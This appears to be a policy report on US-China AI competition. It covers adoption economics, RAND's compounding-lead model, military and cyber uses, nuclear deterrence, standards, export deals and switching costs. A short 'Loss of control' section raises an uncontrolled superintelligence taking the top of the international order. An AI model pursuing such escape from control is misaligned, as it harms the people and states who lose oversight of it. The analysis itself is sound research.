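A country's economic gain from AI depends on how widely it uses AI as well as how good its models are. Suppose AI raises output by 30% wherever firms use it. A country that uses it in 20% of its economy gains 6%, and a country that uses it in 40% gains 12%. If a follower's models raise output by only 20%, using them in 40% of its economy still adds 8%, more than the 6% a leader gains by using better models in 20% of its economy. To gain 12% at that level of use, the leader would need models that raise output by 60%. This calculation treats all uses as equally valuable, so it would mislead if the leader used its AI mainly for research that speeds up everything else, or if the best models could do important jobs that slightly weaker ones couldn't do at all.

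Ding concluded that the United States was better placed than China because it has more software engineers and its businesses adopt computing technology more readily. He reached this conclusion even though his theory seems to favour China, where the government puts adoption first.

Drezner objects that the theory works best in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. The decisive choices also come decades before the shift in power. Wei and Solingen add that governments can block a technology from spreading, as American politicians have tried to do with renewable energy. They also ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. This may be the most serious problem for Ding's argument, which depends on countries needing many years to train enough engineers. If AI can do the engineers' work, the country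 with the best AI might also adopt it fastest.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give reasons to doubt that adoption will be so quick. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving rapidly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. Yet they argue that the pace of transformation will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They see a widening gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and much of the work of running a ministry or a company is open-ended. If they are right, a country's six-month lead in models matters less than a lead of several years in reorganising its institutions.

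There is already some evidence that computing power does not automatically become national power. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, enough to produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. As of February, these chips had not changed the foundations of national power. Pruet and colleagues suggest that the models may not be capable enough, or that people may be using them the way early factory owners used electricity, as a direct replacement for a central steam engine.

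### When an economic lead compounds

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models the conditions under which an early lead in AGI keeps growing until the follower can no longer compete. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which generates experience that improves the AI, and the resulting income pays for more hardware. The follower can counteract this by imitating the leader and investing.

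Sytsma gives the leader the same six-month initial advantage in each of four illustrative cases:

| Case | Main assumptions | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | Leads fade fast, and hardware severely limits use | The follower catches up |
| Stable gap | Leads fade at a moderate pace | The lead lasts but stays limited |
| Development flywheel | Leads fade fast, but use and quality reinforce each other very strongly | The gap becomes extreme |
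| Intelligence explosion | A lead in AI quality feeds on itself | The gap becomes extreme |

In the flywheel case, a country could become dominant without superintelligence, using AI that is only about as productive as a human worker and does not improve itself. But Sytsma gets this result by setting the links between use and quality at 0.9, where the highest value considered is 1. Sytsma calls such values speculative because there is no precedent from which to estimate them. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that countries can deploy it reliably, which removes most of the obstacles that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan emphasise.

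The model's implications for a follower are probably more reliable than its estimates. Acting while the gap is small works much better than acting later. A follower can often delay or prevent a flywheel, where wide use matters as much as model quality, but it can do little about an intelligence explosion that is already under way.

### Influence over information

*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) predicts that people will experience more and more of life through AI. If so, the country whose companies build the models could influence what people elsewhere read and believe. That influence would become national power only if people abroad used the models, the models consistently favoured that country's views, and users trusted the answers. Any of these conditions can fail, because governments can ban a foreign model, users can compare it with a rival's,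 and anyone with the skills can retrain an open-weight model to remove its slant. This kind of influence therefore depends on foreign users at least as much as on having the best model.

AI may also help a government learn what its rivals are hiding. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological ones, such as how a weapon works. An AI could infer a social secret from patterns in people's behaviour. It could uncover a technological secret by making the same discovery independently, which would leave no theft to detect. Researchers did this with public-key cryptography, which the British intelligence agency GCHQ had invented and kept secret for years before others described it openly. This advantage would be hard to keep one-sided, because a rival with AI a few months behind could start uncovering the leader's secrets too.

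### Military capability

Cyber operations offer the quickest route from a better model to a military advantage, because the work is all done in software. In April, for example, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public because of its hacking ability. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) emphasises the model's ability to find flaws that had escaped earlier detection. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's independent review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not establish how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice.

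The exclusive period lasted only until June, when Anthropic released a similar model to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A government with sole access for those two months could have repaired its own systems, as Firefox's developers did with their browser, or broken into foreign ones, though break-ins would become less useful as the targets fixed their software. A private company can also control a national lead, as Anthropic did by choosing who got access.

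AI mostly makes targeting faster. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began on 28 February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

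Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike. Whatever the cause, a system that proposes targets faster than people can check them also produces mistakes faster. The war is limited evidence about a conflict with China, which could do far more than Iran to disrupt the networks and data such a system depends on.

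The United States could use AI this way because it had already built the technology into its targeting. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces integrate it. He said that an army that can't do this won't benefit from AI, even when plenty of it is available.

Autonomous weapons depend more on manufacturing. Better software can make each drone more effective, but a country still has to build the drones and replace its losses. If one country's drones are twice as effective but its opponent can build three times as many, better software may not be enough to win. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter.

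Weapons research could matter most in the long run. As an illustration, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. They note that there are still very few measurements of AI's effect on science. Testing new sensors at sea, manufacturing them and installing them would also take time.

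### Decisive strategic advantage

The dominance doctrine expects the winner of the race to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, equated with "complete world domination". Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, expects superintelligence to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade. The argument needs all of these premises:

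1. The leader's AI gets far ahead and stays there long enough to matter.
2. It develops new weapons faster than rivals' AI can develop countermeasures.
3. The leader can manufacture and deploy those weapons before its rivals respond.
4. The weapons can neutralise the rivals' nuclear forces.
5. The rivals then do what the leader wants.

The first premise depends on AI-driven research outpacing copying, but even a modest lead might sometimes produce a sudden military advantage. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a move that looks attractive but leads to disaster six steps later. A country whose AI can plan seven steps ahead can use the move as a trap, and an opponent whose AI can plan only five steps ahead won't foresee the disaster.

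Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to turning a lead in AI into national power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence perfect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence is likely, because both would be extremely complex and the attacker could not test them under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead.

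A simple calculation supports Fearon's argument. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two would survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13%. Even if the attack is 99.9% effective, there is an 18% chance that at least one weapon survives. Independence is a simplification, because an attack on the command system could disable many weapons at once. But the attacker would still have to risk its cities on a method it had never fully tested.

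The rival's own AI makes disarming it harder still. A country six months behind would have capable systems with which to hide launchers, design decoys and look for intrusions, and it needs only a few of its weapons to survive an attack. Spies might also steal the leader's designs. The leader also has to build what its AI invents, and by Sytsma's figures, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to bring into operation, longer than any lead either country has had so far.

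Superior power may not make other countries obey either. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose its will. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was trying to determine who governed those countries. Forcing a rival to shut down its AI programme might require less control, though China, unlike those opponents, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

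These objections can't prove a decisive advantage impossible, because a superintelligence might find a method nobody has thought of. But they make such an advantage a poor basis for planning. Even a lead too small to disarm China could matter a great deal to the many countries without nuclear weapons, because the leader could use conventional force or economic pressure against them.

Fear of a disarming strike could weaken deterrence even if the strike would never work. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that thinks its nuclear forces will soon be useless has a reason to act before then. Pruet and colleagues expect this temptation to be much stronger if AI's benefits arrive abruptly, since a country gradually falling behind would lose more by attacking than by waiting.

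### Loss of control

All these routes to power assume that the AI does what its operators want. A more capable system gives its country more power as long as it does so, but could do more damage if it stopped. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence beyond human control could end up at the top of the international order instead of any country.

Less dramatic failures also weaken a lead. If a general can't trust an AI's plan, or an engineer has to check every line of its code, much of the gain in speed disappears. A slightly weaker system that people can rely on might give its country more usable power. Sytsma assumes that AGI is controllable, so the paper's economic results exclude this possibility.

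### Political effects at home

AI can also affect how much of its wealth and technology a country can use. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. GDP would have to rise by a third to keep workers' total income where it was. At 15% growth that takes about two years, but the people who lose their jobs may not be the ones whose wages recover. A government could tax the gains to compensate those who lose their jobs, and might then have broad support for using AI further. If it doesn't, voters may demand limits on AI, or the government may spend its new wealth on keeping order. China would face similar pressures, though its leaders can suppress opposition more easily.

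In the United States, the government also has to deal with the companies that own the technology. Segal notes that private laboratories have most of the ability to build frontier models and most of the knowledge of those models' strengths and weaknesses. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country would take to turn its computing power to a national purpose after its leaders decided to do so. A country with far more chips than its rival could still be slower to use them in a crisis if they were spread among companies with other customers to serve.

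## Who sets AI standards and supplies other countries?

American companies design most of the advanced chips that other countries use for AI, and Chinese companies release most of the strongest models that anyone can download. Both governments want to turn these positions into lasting influence. Whether they succeed depends on how hard it is for other countries to change suppliers. Changing models is fairly easy, but replacing chips and data centres can take years.

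### Three kinds of rules

Engineers and officials write formal technical standards in international bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has its own groups. One of the joint committee's standards, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Following it is voluntary, but governments can require it in contracts, and members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A company whose methods become the standard has little to change, while its rivals have to pay to adapt. The company can also collect royalties if meeting the standard requires using its patents. So far AI standards have mostly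 covered management, terminology and testing, which leaves little to patent.

Governments make political rules, such as treaties, declarations and laws that other countries copy. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. Some of these companies will find it cheaper to follow the law everywhere than to build a separate European product, and other countries can then copy the law at little cost to them. The EU doesn't earn royalties from this, but it gains leverage because it can fine companies or shut them out of a large market.

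The most valuable AI standards may be those that emerge through widespread use, without a formal vote. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, became a standard this way. Developers write AI software for Nvidia's chips because most data centres have them, and data centres buy those chips because most AI software runs on them. Nvidia earns the profits, and the US government gains leverage because it decides which countries may buy the chips.

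### Huawei and 5G

The usual precedent for turning standards into power is Huawei's role in 5G mobile networks. Huawei's engineers patented new methods and proposed them to 3GPP, the body in which equipment makers and network operators agreed on the 5G standard. In 2016, 3GPP adopted polar codes, an error-correcting method that Huawei had backed, for 5G's control signals, and chose a rival method for the data itself. Phone makers then needed licences for Huawei's patents, and in 2021 Huawei capped its fee at $2.50 per phone.

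Huawei reported about $560 million in royalties for 2022, less than 1% of its revenue. It earned far more by selling equipment. The first 5G networks ran on top of 4G ones, so an operator that already had Huawei's 4G equipment had a good reason to buy its 5G equipment too.

None of this protected Huawei when governments turned against it. Its revenue fell by nearly 29% in 2021, largely because American controls had cut off its supply of chips. In 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, even though it expected the decision to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Huawei couldn't easily retaliate by withholding its patents, because companies that contribute patents to the standard promise to license them on fair terms. Washington's control of scarce chips gave it much more power than Huawei got from the standard.

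Formal standards probably matter even less in AI, because a hospital and a bank can use different models without losing anything, whereas a phone has to use the same signals as its network.

### The American export programme

Under an executive order of July 2025, the US Commerce Department is trying to make American AI products the standard in other countries. Its International Trade Administration wants the next generation of AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values". From April to June 2026, groups of companies could propose export packages covering hardware, data, models, security and applications. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the rollout as late and at times confused. The department still received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion,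 Next Steps* (2026).

On 16 November the department named the first 33 groups. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) explains that American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign governments from a "menu". The groups also get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November companies have been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the whole stack.

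A place on the list helps a company sell abroad but doesn't guarantee buyers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, point out two difficulties. Government support matters most for deals that would not otherwise happen, but those deals are also the most likely to lack a sustainable business case. And the markets where American companies most need help against Chinese competitors are the ones where governments most want to deal with both sides. Winter-Levy and Tawil recommend choosing target countries first and finding out what they want, and they warn that visible US government involvement can put some buyers off. Single-deal applications might address part of this criticism, because a company can start with a real customer's needs.

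The largest deals are in the Gulf, where little of the promised capacity was running by late 2026:

| Country | What the parties announced | Latest reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE | In October, the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, the state-owned AI company, planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips | AMD systems running; an 84-megawatt Nvidia programme due to start in late 2026 |
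| Qatar | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Deal announced on 23 November |

The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, which EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* dates to 2026, would be 4% of the campus described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading the project, may have to build differently. In September, Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the UAE was replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target.

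AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that AMD's chips were serving customers in Saudi Arabia (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*). Nvidia's deliveries depend on licences. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 Washington authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia chips for both G42 and Humain, the same day Humain announced its plan to buy 600,000.

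American companies will use much of this capacity themselves. Of Qatar's 300,000 chips, 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's Nvidia programme. These deals put more of the world's compute under American operators and give the Gulf states a stake in American technology, but they are weaker evidence that Gulf ministries and businesses will use American models.

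Washington is also making chips harder to buy in some of the markets it wants to win. November's licence requirement for five countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, is meant to prevent smuggling. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, also threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. These measures may well protect the American lead in compute, but they make the United States look like a less dependable supplier.

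### China's offer

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the US government released its own AI plan. The Chinese plan calls for helping developing countries build data centres and train people, sharing open-source technology, and writing standards through ISO, IEC and ITU. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on the day China published the plan.

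On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the members and describes the organisation as an effort to shape the rules outside the United Nations system. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presents it as a complement to the UN. It reports that Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended, called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023.

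Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises the founding agreement's aims as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are too general to oblige members to buy anything or change their laws. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. That is not many for the whole developing world, but some trainees will later advise ministers or choose suppliers. Indonesia and Brazil, which joined the organisation in July, were on Washington's licence list by November.

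Open-weight models are China's most widely available AI export. A developer can adapt one to a local language and use it without paying anyone or sending data abroad. If many developers do this, they learn Chinese tools, publish improvements that work with Chinese models, and may eventually pay a Chinese company for hosting or support. But they could easily pay someone else, because anyone with enough chips can host the model, including an American cloud company. Beijing also can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. Open-weight models therefore appeal to countries worried about dependence, but give Beijing little leverage over them.

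Data centres abroad would give China a firmer hold on the countries it supplies. In September 2025 Alibaba announced its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and more in five other countries. Huawei also sells cloud services abroad. Both companies are short of chips, and American pressure makes supplying other countries harder still. In May 2025 Washington warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could breach American export controls. Days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would use 3,000 of the chips, but her office withdrew the statement almost at once.

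### What other countries use

Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in downloads during 2025. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese models had about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American ones about 16%. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one copy can serve many people or none, and automated systems may download the same model repeatedly.

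Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, and found that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but these figures don't favor Microsoft. The high shares in China, Belarus and Russia partly reflect a lack of competition, since OpenAI doesn't offer its services there. The African figure is more informative, because people in most African countries can choose between American and Chinese services.

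American companies seem to lead in paid use, though few publish their sales by region. DeepSeek's high traffic on OpenRouter this autumn shows that developers like cheap Chinese models, but this use brings in little money at such low prices. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, also still has little revenue.

On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) presented it as a rival to Chinese models. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 12 tests. Ergo scored higher on all three of Amazon's internal tests, including one of software engineering (65.4% to 58.6%), but on only one of the nine public tests. Amazon says it kept the internal tasks out of Ergo's training data and considers them the most objective measure, but it chose those tasks itself, and they come from its own businesses.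 The public results suggest that the best Chinese open-weight model is still somewhat stronger.

Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task on the software test, compared with $1.58 for Kimi, so a country that wants an open-weight model no longer has to choose a Chinese one to keep costs down. But Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters take up over a terabyte of memory even at one byte each, and Amazon has optimised the model for its own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easily customers can run it elsewhere at first.

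### Joint rules

No agreement yet sets common limits on AI for both the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

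Two weeks later Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN has the advantage of including both superpowers, but in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on this September excludes everyone else. A year looks very short for developing a framework with any real authority over either country.

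For now, products influence how other countries use AI more than treaties do. A government can sign the Paris Call, join the Shanghai organisation and still buy Nvidia's chips.

### How hard is it to switch?

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users of AI. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). The government did not publish the order, and a legal analysis in Just Security called its breadth "unprecedented". Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

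Customers could replace those models with other American ones, which a second order could also have cut off, or with Chinese open-weight models a few months behind. The harm from losing a supplier depends on how much worse the best replacement is and how long switching takes. A Chinese lag of six to nine months therefore limits American leverage over ordinary users, though not over those who need the very best model.

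The times below are rough estimates:

| What a country replaces | What it has to do | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| A model it reaches over the internet | Sign a new contract, adjust instructions and test again | Days to months |
| AI agents built into offices and public services | Move data and permissions, rebuild connections and retrain staff | Months to a few years |
| AI chips | Obtain new ones, adapt software and often change the network and cooling | Years |

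Winter-Levy and Tawil would support an American export deal with a serious customer in a contested country if the use is "sticky" enough to bring in more American AI later. By that test, an agent that runs a country's tax system is worth more to the United States than a million chatbot users.

A country can estimate its dependence on an AI supplier from the cost of switching to another. Suppose switching would cost a government $200 million, and it expects to use the system for four more years. The current supplier can charge up to $50 million a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the government money. The supplier could also use that margin to extract political favours. If the switching cost falls to $100 million, the most the supplier can extract over the four years also falls to $100 million.

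AI could lower the cost of switching suppliers. GPT-5.5 did well on CAISI's test of rewriting programs in another language, and newer models are probably better. Agents that can adapt software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's would make developers less dependent on Nvidia's CUDA platform, although Huawei would still have to manufacture the chips. These agents would also help American suppliers by making it easier for customers to leave a Chinese cloud.

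Governments can also prepare to switch suppliers by keeping their data in formats that several systems accept, regularly testing a second model, and holding copies of open-weight models. India is already hedging against heavy reliance on American technology, according to Just Security. Every sudden cut-off gives other countries a reason to hedge too, so a supplier that often uses its leverage will probably have less of it in later deals.

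## What would continued US dominance mean?

If American firms stay far ahead in models, compute and foreign sales, they will earn most of the profits from AI, and other countries will get the best systems on terms that American companies and officials set. American AI would probably make allies richer but more exposed to decisions in Washington. A long lead would also give the United States time to be careful with dangerous systems, though nothing would require it to be.

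### Five versions of the outcome

In "The New '90s", Pavel and colleagues imagine an AI that is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. Because this favours attackers, the US government takes direct control of AI development and decides who gets access, choosing not to spread the technology widely. Rivals are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it.

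In Anthropic's scenario, a few private American laboratories lead AI development. They make a major advance in 2028 that China can't match until 2029 or 2030, and Chinese companies sell AI abroad only to a small group of autocracies. The American lead attracts allies and talented researchers, who help to extend it.

In OpenAI's "America's AI Century", the United States pulls ahead in compute, models and customers. In "The US Standard", China adds compute while American construction slows, but Chinese models still lag. Brannen doesn't explain why they lag, which is a serious omission if better chips lead to better models, as Anthropic expects.

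Sullivan and Feldman's World Two is the easiest for the United States because China isn't racing. Washington needs no crash programme and can concentrate on managing its lead. It shares AI selectively with allies and stops China from buying the intellectual property of American AI companies that fail.

| Scenario | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The New '90s | AI favours attackers; the United States needs little from other countries; its AGI does what operators intend and doesn't undermine the state |
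| Anthropic's first scenario | Washington closes the loopholes on chips and distillation; Chinese chipmakers stay years behind; democracies adopt AI quickly |
| America's AI Century | The United States solves its infrastructure bottlenecks |
| The US Standard | Foreign customers trust American companies; alliances hold; Chinese models lag despite more compute |
| World Two | Superintelligence is reachable; breakthroughs are hard to copy; China chooses not to race |

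Some of these conditions conflict. Pavel and colleagues' conditions include a largely self-reliant United States, while Anthropic credits the present lead partly to the chipmakers TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, and to ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Anthropic's version is closer to the situation in 2026.

### Who gets the income

Companies that sell models, chips and data-centre services would receive the income first, along with their shareholders, and the US government could tax it. Allied suppliers such as ASML would get a share. Customers abroad would gain whenever AI was worth more to them than it cost.

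How much those customers keep depends on their next best option. Suppose American AI raises an ally's output by 5% and the best Chinese model would raise it by 4%. The ally would pay up to 1% of its output extra for the American system. If the American lead grew and the Chinese model added only 2%, the ally would pay up to 3%. For an economy of about $5 trillion, roughly the size of Germany's, that raises the maximum American suppliers could charge by $100 billion a year. Competition among American companies could keep the actual price far lower. Competition would do less to limit Washington's political demands, because an export order can apply to all the companies at once.

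Americans wouldn't share the gains equally either. Sullivan and Feldman think the main task at home would be a "new social contract" that turns higher productivity into broad prosperity. Pavel and colleagues assume that policymakers find ways to manage the disruption. That is a strong assumption if AI sharply reduces workers' share of national income.

### What allies would depend on

In June 2026, Washington showed allies what continued US dominance could mean when it cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the European response as a "wake-up call". Five days after the cut-off, G7 leaders meeting in France discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" to get round the restriction, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*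 (2026). In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited about three months for the model.

The order did not single out China, so being an ally gave no protection. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products with little notice. Reiners (2026) finds in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the episode increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty, meaning control over its own AI stack.

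US dominance would give allies their best reason to seek this independence, but it would also make independence harder to achieve. Segal argues that middle powers will never catch up if frontier models keep needing huge amounts of energy, chips and money, and also help to build their successors.

Europeans disagree about what to do instead. *Europe 2031*, a scenario, warns that a Europe without access to the best models could end up "economically and politically sidelined". Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects mainly to what Europe is supposed to give in return for access, such as energy and permitting incentives for the largest cloud companies. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, advised Europe to give up on total independence and strengthen companies that everyone needs, such as ASML and the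 British chip designer Arm.

That would give Europe some leverage, but it would take effect slowly. If ASML stopped delivering machines, American companies would still have their existing chips, whereas a European hospital could lose its AI model overnight. Europe's threat is more useful for negotiating guarantees in advance than for responding to a sudden cut-off.

Poorer countries would have less to bargain with. Segal points out that AI companies themselves could cut off weaker states in disputes over tax or content moderation. These countries could still run open-weight models, probably Chinese ones. In late 2028, a model two years behind the frontier would be about as good as the best models of late 2026, which is good enough for a lot of ordinary work but much less adequate for defending a bank against attackers with the newest American model.

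### Security, Taiwan and a China that is losing

Anthropic expects a US lead to help defenders. American companies and agencies would use AI to fix the security flaws that let Chinese hackers into their systems, and the overall advantage would deter aggression. Pavel and colleagues instead assume that AI mainly helps attackers. The United States can make its allies safer by sharing its models if AI mainly helps defenders, but if it mainly helps attackers, every additional copy is a danger, and allies have to rely on American protection without having the models themselves.

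As long as the American lead depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, Washington has a strong reason to defend the island, and China could set back American AI by blockading it. In the "The New '90s" scenario, the United States needs much less from abroad, which makes its lead safer but gives it one less reason to risk a war for Taiwan. Moving chip production to the United States could therefore protect American AI but leave the Taiwanese more exposed.

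Beijing would probably not accept a long American lead passively. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared it to a Gatling gun in an opponent's hands while China was "still sharpening our swords". If Beijing saw the gap this way, it could spend heavily on its own frontier models, try harder to steal American ones, or threaten supplies of critical minerals to get chip controls lifted. It could also stop competing at the frontier and concentrate on using older models. Pruet and colleagues think Beijing might be tempted to strike first if it expected an abrupt and permanent disadvantage.

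A US lead deters China only if Beijing believes it will be reasonably safe if it holds back. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) thinks an American plan for using AGI would have to be non-violent, preserve adversaries' sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that such a plan may be impossible, and in that case would put diplomacy ahead of pressing the US advantage.

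### Who would write the rules

Because no other country would have an equal product, Americans would decide many questions by default, including what a model refuses to do, which tests it must pass before release, and which foreigners may use it. It is much less clear which Americans would decide, and Anthropic and the Pentagon spent most of 2026 fighting over that question.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, a label that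 lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds.

The courts have so far split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the military considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

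Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and its estimate that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

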